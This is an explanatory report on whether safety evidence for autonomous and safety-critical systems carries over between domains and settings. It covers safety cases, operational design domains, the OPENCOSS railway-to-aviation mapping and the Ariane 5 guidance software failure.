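# Can safety evidence for autonomous systems be reused from one application domain to another?

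## What it means for safety evidence to carry over

Safety evidence, or verification evidence, consists of the test results, analyses, proofs and operating records that a developer offers to support a claim about how a system behaves. Makers of self-driving cars, aircraft systems, autonomous ships and industrial robots spend heavily on it, mostly within their own application domain, a field of use with its own physics, traffic rules, hazards and regulator. If a system or a suite of tests has passed in one domain, how much of this expensive work must its owner repeat in another? Developers of AI agents (systems built on a general AI model that take actions with tools over many steps) face the same question each time an agent tested in one setting is used in another.

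Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao observe in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) that when an autonomous vehicle moves to a new setting, assessors often either keep its entire record of failure-free driving, which can make them overconfident, or discard the record and repeat the tests. Neither is satisfactory, because the record belongs to a context that includes both the system (its software and sensors) and the conditions around it.

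### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it does its job in real use. A shuttle bus specified to brake for adults, and shown to do so, passes verification but may fail validation outside a primary school, where it must also brake for children.

Both kinds of result go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, taken from a British defence standard, requires a compelling argument that covers one use of the system in one environment. Adelard, a safety consultancy, and BSI's *safety case* (2023), a vocabulary entry for automated vehicles from the British standards body, give nearly identical definitions. Because all three limit the conclusion to one application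 and one environment, a safety case under any of them does not show that a system is safe in general.

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. Suppose a company runs a driverless shuttle around a business park at 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second. The claim is that the shuttle will stop before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead. The evidence comes from two sets of tests. In one, the sensors detected pedestrians at 12 metres and triggered the brakes within half a second. In the other, the brakes slowed the shuttle by 2.5 metres per second every second on the park's dry asphalt. The argument is that the shuttle travels at most 2.5 metres before braking starts and 5 metres while braking, so it stops within 7.5 metres, at least 4.5 metres short of the pedestrian.

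On packed snow, braking slows the shuttle by only 1 metre per second every second. Braking alone takes 12.5 metres, the total stopping distance is 15 metres, and the shuttle reaches the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. Every test result from the business park is still true, but the safety argument fails because it relied on an assumption about the road surface that nobody at the park had much reason to write down.

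Road regulators have recently built international rules around this structure. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the framework centres on a safety case. Manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems, show that their simulation tools are credible and keep monitoring vehicles after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft set no numerical pass mark and that a manufacturer has to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Old results therefore count only to the extent that the manufacturer can connect them to the new claim and persuade an authority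 of the connection.

### Designed conditions and actual conditions

A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which its makers designed it to work safely. The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a driving feature meant only for controlled-access freeways in slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. According to Sidley, the draft UN rules require a manufacturer's ODD to cover geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet.

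The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions in the place where a system is deployed, regardless of what its designers had in mind. In its standard 34503 on describing operating conditions for automated driving, ISO (2023) distinguishes the TOD, which is a description of an environment, from the operational design domain (ODD), which is a specification of the system. According to ISO, the ODD ought to cover everything in the TOD, but the TOD will often contain conditions that the ODD leaves out, and no practical ODD definition will be exhaustive.

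A system can be safe throughout its operational design domain (ODD) and unsafe in a town whose conditions only partly fall within it. WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, a University of Warwick report, gives the example of a system that is safe in one area and unsafe in the next. If a shuttle's ODD excludes snow and the new town has snow on twenty days a year, the shuttle's test record doesn't show that it is safe on those days. Either the operator keeps it in the depot, or the shuttle has to detect that it has left its ODD and carry out a fallback such as pulling over, and that fallback needs its own safety evidence.

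An ODD lists conditions, but a test also needs events. These come from a scenario, which describes how a situation unfolds over time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four levels of detail in common use. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". An abstract scenario puts that sentence into machine-readable form. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a walking speed between 1 and 3 metres per second, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a tester can run it. Developers keep large scenario libraries and search them for scenarios that suit a given ODD.

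Overlap between the ODD and the TOD is still not enough, because frequency matters as well. The operational profile records how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues describe the ODD as an operational profile with the frequencies left out, and they define the probability of failure per scenario as

pfs = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the operational profile. The vehicle determines I; the place determines Op. Take the shuttle again, on dry asphalt, and suppose it fails only when someone steps out closer than its 7.5-metre stopping distance. If that happens in one situation in 100,000 at the business park and one in 1,000 on a street of terraced houses, the shuttle is a hundred times more likely to fail on the street. The software and the weather are the same, and both places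 may lie wholly inside the ODD.

### One system, many deployments

WMG asks for two safety cases to account for the difference between machine and place. The system safety case is the developer's argument that the system is safe in its ODD. It stays the same across deployments until someone modifies the system, at which point it needs a new assessment. The operational safety case is an argument that the system is safe in one particular TOD, so it changes with every deployment.

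The shuttle's braking and detection tests belong to the system case, so the hill town's operator can cite them unchanged. The operator still has to show what the town contains, how much of it falls inside the ODD, and what happens on days when conditions fall outside it. The business park's record of safe running depends on both the shuttle and the park's operational profile, so a thousand uneventful trips past office car parks are weak evidence that the shuttle would be safe on a school run.

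An operator who finds that the new town does not fit the ODD may be tempted to widen the ODD. The system case would then have to be reopened, even if no code changed, because it claimed safety only within the old limits. Regulators already see a similar problem with robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where participants raised, among other difficulties, the repurposing of robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits.

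### What can be reused

People use "reuse" to describe two broad practices. In method reuse, engineers apply a test technique or argument pattern in a new domain and produce new results there. In evidence reuse, they rely in the new domain on results from the old one. Within these two categories, five things might carry over.

Of the things that can carry over between domains, a vocabulary or file format is the least substantial. ISO sorts the contents of an operational design domain (ODD) into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Someone describing a harbour could use those headings for its quays, tides and tugs. That would make the description easier to compare with others, but it would not transfer any claim about safety.

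Safety methods carry over between domains more easily than results do. In fault tree analysis, an analyst starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The technique works for both a train door and an infusion pump, though each needs its own tree. In *Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems*, Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder (2021) compared software safety standards in fields including aeronautics, cars, railways, nuclear power and health care, and outlined an eight-step process that could be used in all of them. More than half the steps are generic, including hazard analysis and compiling the safety case. Verification and validation are specific to each domain, because its standards prescribe or recommend their own techniques. The domains also differ on how much risk is acceptable. These findings are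 a good argument for sharing methods, but they give little support for sharing results, since most of the results come from verification and validation.

A component's test record is evidence in the strict sense. Standards for industrial electronics and for cars both recognise "proven in use" arguments, which use a long service history to support a claim about future service. If a pressure sensor has worked reliably in chemical plants for ten years, its maker might offer that record to a car manufacturer. How strongly the record supports using the sensor in a car depends on how closely the heat, vibration and workload under the bonnet resemble those in the plants.

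Developers can reuse a scenario in a new domain without reusing its test results. ISO gives the example of a blind-spot detection scenario, which could take place on a motorway or a city-centre road. A developer who finds this scenario in a library does not have to devise and write it, but still has to run the vehicle through it. If the run is simulated, the simulator must also be credible for the new conditions. WMG points out that once the ODD includes rain, the simulator must reproduce rain's effects on the sensors.

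The most ambitious thing to reuse is a verdict on the whole system. American medical regulators do a version of this under "substantial equivalence", accepting a new device by comparing it with an existing one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues group this with other rules that require a new or modified system to be no worse than what it replaces. They object that such rules leave open how much weight the earlier judgement should carry once new evidence arrives. A verdict also leaves out more than the other four do, because people can cite an approval without its conditions, while a test record at least shows what was tested.

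### Questions to put to each case

Four questions apply to every case that follows.

1. What exactly was reused? A company that announces it has brought aviation-grade safety to cars may have brought a method, a part or only some terminology.
2. Did anyone check its assumptions in the new setting? Participants in the workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe wanted an assurance case (the wider term for a safety case, covering properties such as security too) to be explicit about what it assumes of the system and of the environment. Without that list, a later user has little to check against.
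3. Who accepted it? A developer's own engineers, a paying customer and a public authority run different risks when they say yes. The answer also varies by country: as Sidley notes, European authorities test and approve a vehicle type before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own.
4. What happened afterwards? An accident is informative. A quiet period is less so, since the shuttle could run all winter on snow without anyone stepping in front of it.

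The cases also differ in how much changes between the old setting and the new one. A move from road to sea is a change of domain, so stopping distances, right-of-way rules, typical hazards and the regulator all change. A move from one city to another is a change of conditions within a domain. The physics and most of the rules stay the same, but what the system encounters, and how often, changes. Even a change of season in one city is a change of conditions, and it can greatly reduce how much the earlier evidence is worth. In one worked example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new.

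This report covers both changes of domain and changes of setting within a domain because they invite different mistakes. Few people would use a car's crash record to certify a ferry, so changes of domain mainly test whether methods, formats and components can be reused. When the same car moves to a new city, it seems reasonable to keep the original safety conclusion, and finding a difference that would invalidate it takes some effort. AI agents are harder to classify because a new set of tools or users might amount to a new setting or an entirely different domain, and it is often unclear beforehand which.

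## A railway computer reused in aircraft

An operating system is a promising candidate for evidence reuse because it does much the same work everywhere. It divides processor time and memory among programs and keeps a fault in one from spreading to the rest. In *An Industrial Experience in Cross Domain Assurance Projects* (2015), Ruiz, Larrucea and colleagues describe an attempt to take such a system, and the computing unit it runs on, from railways into aviation. They call the pair an execution platform. The team came from Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, and Thales Avionics, a French maker of aircraft electronics.

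The study was part of OPENCOSS, a European research project that ran from 2011 to 2015. Changing a certified system can force its makers to rebuild the entire body of arguments and evidence, according to the European Union's project record, CORDIS's *Open Platform for EvolutioNary Certification Of Safety-critical Systems*. The partners hoped to cut the recurring cost of certifying a component by 40% when it moved between systems and by 30% when it moved between markets such as rail and aviation (Simula, *OPENCOSS*).

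### Matching two standards

The platform's existing documents complied with EN 50128, the European standard for railway software. To install the platform in an aircraft, the team had to show compliance with DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. They set out to compile a "qualification dossier" for the certifying authority, containing plans, specifications, test and analysis results, and summaries, and to draw as much of it as they could from the railway documents.

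Ruiz and colleagues set three criteria for reuse. The railway development process had to be usable under aviation's rules. The aviation team had to have the design details, which rules out a sealed unit supplied with only a certificate. And the platform had to do the same job in the aircraft that railway engineers had specified for it.

The work took four steps:

1. The team entered both standards into a software tool in one common format, so that they could compare a railway requirement with an aviation requirement.
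2. They recorded how closely each railway activity or document corresponded to an aviation one. They called the result an equivalence map.
3. They traced the railway objectives to the aviation objectives and combined them into a single set of requirements, as the basis for claiming an equivalent level of safety.
4. They listed the work still missing wherever a match was partial or absent.

The tool then applied the map to the railway project's records and generated compliance records for DO-178C.

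Of the items, 27.75% matched fully, 53% matched partially, and 19.23% had no counterpart. In a partial match, for example, both standards might require a test report, but only the aviation standard might require someone outside the development team to review it. The railway report would count, but the review would still need to be done.

Some of the mismatch comes from a difference in approach. Ruiz and colleagues write that EN 50128 prescribes features of the product, while DO-178C prescribes the process that produces it. The two industries also divide the work differently, as these examples from the mapping show.

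| Subject in the railway standard | Where aviation deals with it |
|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | No equivalent |
| Validation | At the level of the aircraft or system, under a separate standard |
| Generic software development | Not in DO-178C; the nearest thing is a Technical Standard Order, which covers equipment with a defined function before anyone picks the aircraft |
| Deployment and maintenance | Not in DO-178C; the rules on continued airworthiness have a similar aim |

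Railway evidence on validation or maintenance may therefore still be useful in aviation, but to a different team seeking a different approval.

The percentages count items in the standards, so they are a poor guide to effort. A partial match might involve months of testing, and a full match only a short planning document. A match also does not show that an old result still holds. Two standards can both require a timing analysis, but the railway's analysis can still be wrong for the aircraft's processor.

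Katrina Attwood of the University of York, another OPENCOSS partner, raised this problem at a seminar while the project was under way. In *The role of the safety-case lexicon in cross-domain translation*, Attwood (2013) warned that a change of context may invalidate evidence and so undermine the claim it supports. Her example was a monitoring component that checked whether a US military aircraft's landing gear had descended. Engineers then reused it in European cars to check whether the brakes had failed. Timing mattered more in the car, and the word "hazard" had a different meaning. The US military standard applies it to any condition that can hurt people or damage equipment, property or the environment. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, limits it to potential sources of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour.

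A hazard list that is complete for a car could therefore leave out dangers in an aircraft that come from equipment working as designed. Attwood concluded that "push-button reuse" of safety arguments was not possible, and wondered whether it would even be desirable.

### How much work the mapping saved

Ruiz and colleagues estimate that their approach could improve activities that account for 41.5% of all assurance and certification effort. They report two savings, about 26.95% "based on our experience" and 54.4% with their approach, but do not say what either is a percentage of.

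The 54.4% saving cannot apply to all assurance and certification effort, because the approach affects only 41.5% of it. If it applies only to the affected activities, it comes to about 23% of the total, short of OPENCOSS's 30% target. The 26.95% may be the saving from reusing railway documents by hand, and the 54.4% the saving from doing the same job with the tool, but the wording allows other readings, so neither percentage is a safe basis for a budget. The longer journal version, *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains* (Ruiz, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues, 2017), concludes that the approach can reduce certification costs, but its abstract gives no figure for the reduction.

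The savings come from desk work, whatever the baseline. The activities Ruiz and colleagues single out for improvement are specifying equivalences between the standards, tracing compliance and working out which requirements apply to the reused project. Finding the aviation counterpart of a railway document in half the time saves money, but it doesn't make the tests in that document any more valid for an aircraft.

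### Whether an aviation authority accepted it

The team planned to present the dossier to a certifying authority, but the 2015 paper reports no authority's decision on it. A companion paper, *A Tool Suite for Assurance Cases and Evidences* (Ruiz, Larrucea and Espinoza, 2015), uses the platform as an example for building a scenario for the project's software. The 2017 article reports validation by practitioners, so engineers found the method workable, but nothing in these accounts indicates that a regulator relied on the result. Thales was considering a family of related products to reduce the cost of recertification.

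An authority would not normally have approved the platform by itself anyway. Ruiz López points out in *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems* that certification takes place at the system level, which makes components hard to assess. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) partly addresses this problem for software reused between aviation projects. Under its *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the developer of an operating system or software library goes through every objective of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and claims full, partial or no credit for it. For each claim, the developer lists its assumptions and the work left for the company installing the component.

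Under the FAA's definition, a developer can't claim full credit for an objective if the installer has to do anything more to meet it, even if the developer has specified exactly what the installer must do. The developer also loses the credit for an objective if an assumption behind it fails, such as the assumption that the installer will use the same compiler with the same options. The installer normally has to do the timing, memory and integration work for the new computer, as well as any ground and flight tests.

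The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product or piece of equipment that contains the component. Later projects can then use the unchanged component without the FAA reviewing its data again, provided that they stay within the letter's limitations and nobody identifies a new safety, installation, operational, functional or performance concern. This is full reuse of evidence, with the authority's consent. However, the FAA must stress in the letter that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. The developer must also keep a list of everyone who uses the component, so that a fault in one aircraft can prompt checks in the rest.

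All of this applies only to software built to aviation's own standard. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows an earlier approval of older software to support a new installation, but only if that approval was based on a previous edition of DO-178, so a railway approval doesn't qualify. A company could still propose another way of showing compliance, because the FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) describes the aviation standard as only one means of gaining approval. The company would have to persuade the authority that its alternative was good enough.

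In 2019 the US FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began work on a more general approach, setting up a task force to decide how aviation could judge other industries' standards. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023) sets out twenty criteria, each stating something a sound development process has to achieve without prescribing how. The task force tried them on ISO 26262.

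EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) proposed that standards bodies and industry groups carry out such assessments and that the authorities then recognise suitable standards in published guidance. It opposed having the authorities apply the criteria when certifying a single product, because different projects might get inconsistent answers. With this recognition, a company would not have to justify another industry's standard from scratch, but it would still have to show that its component suited the aircraft.

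### Components sold with their evidence

Software companies already sell components by promising that their safety evidence can be reused. *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026), from DDC-I, a supplier of aircraft operating systems, bases its claimed cost savings on the FAA's rules for reusable components. Customers can install a certified program without recompiling it, and authorities can accept the accompanying evidence without requiring all the verification to be repeated. For railways, SYSGO's *A modular train control system* advertises PikeOS, an operating system with certificates for SIL 4, the highest of the four railway safety integrity levels. SYSGO adds that PikeOS also meets the requirements for the step-by-step certification used in modular aircraft electronics, and that customers can reuse its certification documents under fixed conditions.

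These are sales claims, and whether they hold depends on how the computer is used. DDC-I itself warns that processor cores which share memory can slow one another down and lengthen a program's worst-case running time. Suppose tests on a train computer showed that the operating system never took more than 50 microseconds to switch between tasks. If an aircraft manufacturer runs the same program on the same chip but turns on a second core, a switch may have to wait for memory. The manufacturer therefore has to measure the switching time again for the aircraft, even though the 50-microsecond result is still true of the train.

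Despite such products, the rate of software reuse in aviation is very low compared with many other industries, according to Dieudonné, Bayha and Müller. They blame incomplete rules in the aviation standards, which deal almost exclusively with software first certified for one particular project and with large units such as whole applications.

The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows suppliers to develop a part before they know which vehicle will use it. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and produces evidence from those assumptions. The car manufacturer later checks the assumptions against the actual design. For example, the supplier of an operating system might assume that a separate chip will restart the computer if it freezes. If the car has no such chip, the manufacturer must add one, have the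 supplier change the software, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

Car makers can also reuse safety documents from aviation. eeNews Europe's *DO-178 software reuse in the ISO 26262 domain reduces cost* describes VirtuOS, a project in which two Berlin research groups and the software company OpenSynergy concluded that almost all the documents produced for DO-178 were reusable under ISO 26262. That share is much higher than the 27.75% of full matches in the railway study, but the two results are hard to compare because a document can be "reusable" and still need additions.

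Gallina, Kashiyarandi and colleagues note in *Enabling Cross-domain Reuse of Tool Qualification Certification Artefacts* that ISO 26262 accepts software-checking tools developed to DO-330, aviation's standard for such tools, even for car projects at the most demanding safety level. They also compared DO-330 with IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, and found that only one task, writing the source code, was fully the same in both. Most other tasks overlapped in part. They expected a company to reuse much of its work and put most of its new effort into what only the new standard required.

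Hardware is harder to carry over because its surroundings can damage it. The European Space Agency funded a study of whether spacecraft could use processors and software made for cars. *Mapping of Automotive and Space Standards* (Kosmidis, 2023) found the software standards fairly close, but developers would have to repeat verification with independent staff and, for the most critical software, show that their tests covered the compiled machine code as well.

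The chips would need new radiation tests. Car standards also cover radiation, but some of their methods are less strict and focus on other sources, such as neutrons. Kosmidis tried the mapping on a small case, NVIDIA's Xavier automotive platform, and judged that a chip with the relevant car qualifications was a good candidate for missions up to class III in ESA's classification. Even with the extra tests, it would start from a much better position than an ordinary commercial chip.

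### The railway's three safety cases

Railway engineers have long had to separate what is true of a product from what is true of one installation. The product might be an axle counter, a trackside device that detects whether a train has left a stretch of line. EN 50129, the companion standard for railway signalling, divides the safety case into three levels.

- The generic product safety case covers the device itself. It might show that the counter registers every wheel within stated limits of speed, temperature and wheel size.
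- The generic application safety case covers a type of use, such as controlling the barriers at level crossings, whichever crossing that may be.
- The specific application safety case covers one installation, including the distances, wiring and settings at a particular crossing.

Each safety case relies on the one above it and must meet that case's conditions. If the product case assumes wheels above a certain diameter, the engineers at the crossing must check whether trains with smaller wheels use the line.

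The same division applies to cross-acceptance, in which one railway authority accepts a product that another has approved, without assessing it again. Cross-acceptance is possible for generic products and generic applications but not for specific applications, because no other authority has examined that particular crossing. Someone who wants to use an approval in another country starts from a sound safety case for the original setting, identifies what differs in the new setting, assesses the resulting risks and shows that any adaptations control them.

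WMG similarly separates a system safety case from an operational safety case, but the railway scheme adds a middle level for a whole class of uses. Operators of driverless shuttles could use a similar level for "business parks" or "school streets", provided that the members of each class were really alike. In railway terms, the Thales platform was a generic product. One railway authority could accept another's approval of it, but aviation authorities are not part of that arrangement.

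Railways may rely more on generic product cases if trains adopt modular onboard computers. Europe's Rail's *Onboard platform blueprint for later EU RAIL phases established and disseminated* (2026) sets out a blueprint for a modular onboard platform. The project had already run a laboratory demonstration of train control, radio communication and diagnostics, and was still drafting recommendations for standards based on the remaining gaps.

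### Why an operating system is an easy case

An operating system has a fixed specification. Engineers can write down the correct response to each request a program can make and test for it. The system's surroundings are mainly a processor, a compiler, memory and other software, so the developer can list its assumptions about them in a table and the installer can check each one. Engineers can also measure the physical conditions that affect the hardware, such as heat, vibration and radiation.

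A shuttle's pedestrian detector is different because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Its developers test it on a sample of people and streets, and the results depend on how well that sample represents the place where the shuttle will run. An installer working from a table like the FAA's can confirm the assumption "same compiler" in minutes, but confirming that local pedestrians resemble the ones in the tests might take months of observation. That assumption could also stop being true when people start wearing winter coats. The EASA and FAA task force left artificial intelligence and machine learning out of its twenty criteria, on the grounds that their challenges go far beyond the usual questions of software development.

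The railway study therefore supports reusing evidence for the computer underneath an autonomous system much more than for the software that interprets the world and decides what to do. A car maker could rely on an operating system's evidence that one program can't overwrite another's memory, but that evidence wouldn't show whether the vehicle will recognise a child on a scooter. Even with a fixed specification, reuse can fail if nobody checks the specification's assumptions, as it did when guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket flew on Ariane 5.

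## The Ariane 4 guidance software reused on Ariane 5

Ariane 5, a satellite launcher developed for the European Space Agency (ESA), first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the launch sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. Its guidance units were almost the same as those on Ariane 4, an earlier launcher that was still flying successfully. ESA and the French space agency, CNES, set up an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the board traced the loss to a calculation that Ariane 5 did not need.

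### The failure, step by step

An inertial reference system uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one running as a backup. They sent their measurements to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles.

Before launch, an alignment function in each unit finds which way is down and which way is north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. Alignment takes 45 minutes or more, so the Ariane engineers had let the function keep running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it quickly and still use a short launch window. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature,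 but its engineers kept it, and the function ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

The board reconstructed what happened next:

1. The alignment function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew far larger than the engineers expected.
2. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the backup unit tried to convert the number from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too big, and the conversion caused an error.
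3. The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down. Less than a tenth of a second later the active unit shut down for the same reason.
4. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

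The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later. Search teams recovered both units, and data stored in the units confirmed the sequence. The software failed in the same way when engineers ran it in a simulation of the flight's real trajectory.

### Why the conversion had no protection

The engineers had analysed every operation that might cause this type of error and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a variable takes processor time, and they wanted to use no more than 80% of the unit's capacity, so they protected only four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep them within range. Project partners at several contractual levels made this decision together.

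The engineers were right about the range on Ariane 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizontal bias peaked at 8,000 on an Ariane 4 flight, a quarter of the limit, which left a comfortable margin. If a new rocket's speed makes the bias five times larger, it reaches 40,000 and exceeds the limit.

It is less clear how good the original reasoning was. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) defends it as a correct analysis of the Ariane 4 trajectory. The Lions board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off. The board's finding is more damaging for reuse, because an engineer can't check "there is a large margin" against the new rocket's speed, as they could with "valid up to this horizontal speed". Even the justification that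 did exist was hard to find, because the source code didn't refer to it and the project's documentation was enormous.

The unit was designed to shut down because engineers were in the habit of planning for random hardware faults. If each of two units has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down during a launch, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to a software fault, because two identical units that receive the same input will both fail. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argues that engineers should use identical units only if they can prove the design free of such faults, and should otherwise use units of different designs.

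Nobody had a strong reason to keep the alignment function running. The board attributed this to "commonality" with Ariane 4, and presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well. FlightGlobal's *What went wrong* gives cost as the reason Ariane 5 carried Ariane 4 units. Engineers made a similar choice on an American rocket launched in 1999. According to Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, they kept an unnecessary filter in the guidance software for "consistency", and a wrongly entered constant in that filter left a military satellite in a useless orbit.

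The calculation that overflowed may have been obsolete even on Ariane 4. Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, draws on a later paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the inquiry board. The original Ariane 4 unit had mechanical gyroscopes. When engineers replaced them with laser gyroscopes, they rewrote the software in a new programming language. They reproduced a calculation that, by the board's best guess, had made sense only for the mechanical gyroscopes. O'Halloran described the problem as a subtle "re-use" of old requirements. Ladkin says there was no software reuse at all. That is true of the change of gyroscopes, but the Ariane 5 unit had practically the same software as the laser unit on Ariane 4.

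### Why no test caught it

The project had two good opportunities to find the fault on the ground.

The first was in testing the unit alone. Its supplier tested it rigorously against environmental factors, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to require, but never ran it through an Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. It could have done so by placing the unit on a turntable and feeding in simulated acceleration signals. The board was certain this test would have exposed the fault. The supplier didn't run it because the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

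The second was in the simulations of the whole flight. Engineers ran many of these, with real equipment connected wherever possible, and originally planned to include the inertial units. In 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead. They had four reasons:

- They considered the units fully qualified by their own tests.
- The electronics generating the test signals could not match the precision of the real sensors.
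- They could simulate equipment failures only with a model.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

The board agreed that these arguments were technically valid but thought the engineers should have accepted a less accurate simulation so they could test the real unit in the complete system. It also saw a definite risk in assuming that the unit's qualification, or its previous use on Ariane 4, had validated it for the new rocket.

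The first of the four reasons was that the team running the simulations relied on the unit's qualification. But the qualification tests followed a specification that omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory, so the gap remained. All the major partners took part in the project's reviews, and none of them noticed it. Furniss, reporting the findings in *Flight International*, quotes the CNES chairman, Alain Bensoussan, as saying "We are all at fault." The board recommended having reviewers from outside the project examine the substance of arguments rather than just confirm that verification had been done.

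### What the Ariane 4 record was worth

Furniss puts the unit's record at 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, though some of those rockets may have carried the older mechanical version. Even if all 57 count, and each was an independent trial under the same conditions, they show with 95% confidence only that the unit fails in fewer than about one launch in 20. On Ariane 5's trajectory, with the alignment function running, it would have failed practically every time.

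Both figures can be true of the same software, because the two rockets had different operational profiles. The fault was there on Ariane 4 too, but an Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to trigger it. Another thousand Ariane 4 launches would therefore have made people more confident in the unit without revealing the fault.

The Ariane 4 record was accurate. The flights had succeeded, the unit had passed its environmental tests, and the horizontal bias had stayed within range. But to use that record for Ariane 5, engineers also had to assume that Ariane 5 would not gain horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. Nobody attached this assumption to the unit as a condition of use, so the engineers who received the unit did not have to check it.

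The Ariane 5 engineers knew their rocket's trajectory, but to see why it mattered to the reused software, they had to know the size of one number inside a function that served no purpose in flight. That is harder to notice than snow on a driverless shuttle's route, which the operator can see. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of the limits that result from how it was built, and concluded that such a declaration would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

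### What the engineers should have done

Specialists soon disagreed about what kind of mistake this was. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected their explanations and found that programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and managers could each make a case for their own. Nuseibeh considered all the explanations valid, but they lead to different remedies, some more likely than others to have saved the rocket.

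If it was a design fault, the engineers should have protected the conversion or kept the unit running after an error. The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. Following that recommendation would probably have worked, without anyone having to foresee the effect of the new trajectory. The horizontal bias was useless after lift-off, so a wrong value would have done no harm. But if the steering depended on a value, continuing with a wrong one could be as dangerous as shutting down.

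Jézéquel and Meyer call the failure a "reuse specification error". They argue that the programmers should have written the largest permitted horizontal bias into the code as a condition that any later user must satisfy. Reviewers of the Ariane 5 software would then have checked that condition and found that the new rocket did not meet it.

In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) doubts that this would have happened. Engineers who thought an overflow improbable might have omitted the condition or written it wrongly. Jézéquel and Meyer's own example checks a number that is already an integer, whereas the real failure occurred while the unit was producing the integer. The supplier's reviewers also lacked the Ariane 5 trajectory, so they could not have told whether the rocket would break the condition. Ladkin largely agrees with Garlington but keeps one part of the proposal,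 that engineers should document the ranges they assume and a safety case should examine them.

Garlington's last objection points to the specification. Le Lann argues that the programmers made no mistake, because they could not be expected to guess a rocket's horizontal speed, which is a matter of physics. In his view, the engineers responsible for the whole rocket should have supplied the range of speeds and specified that alignment must end at lift-off. He points out that the flight would have failed in the same way if the supplier had built the same conversion into a chip. This is a convincing account of who had the necessary knowledge, but it relies heavily on the early specification. O'Halloran noted that when engineers wrote the unit's requirements, they may not have been able to foresee that Ariane 5 would have no use for quick realignment. They would have had to revisit the question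 as the design developed, which is close to Nuseibeh's conclusion that the project made a risky decision and never reviewed it.

Testing is the measure most likely to have caught the fault in practice. Jézéquel and Meyer play it down because nobody can test everything, but the missing test was an ordinary flight along the planned trajectory. It needed only the trajectory and a real unit, and it would have worked even if nobody suspected the horizontal bias. A written limit takes less effort to check, but engineers can write down only the assumptions they know they are making.

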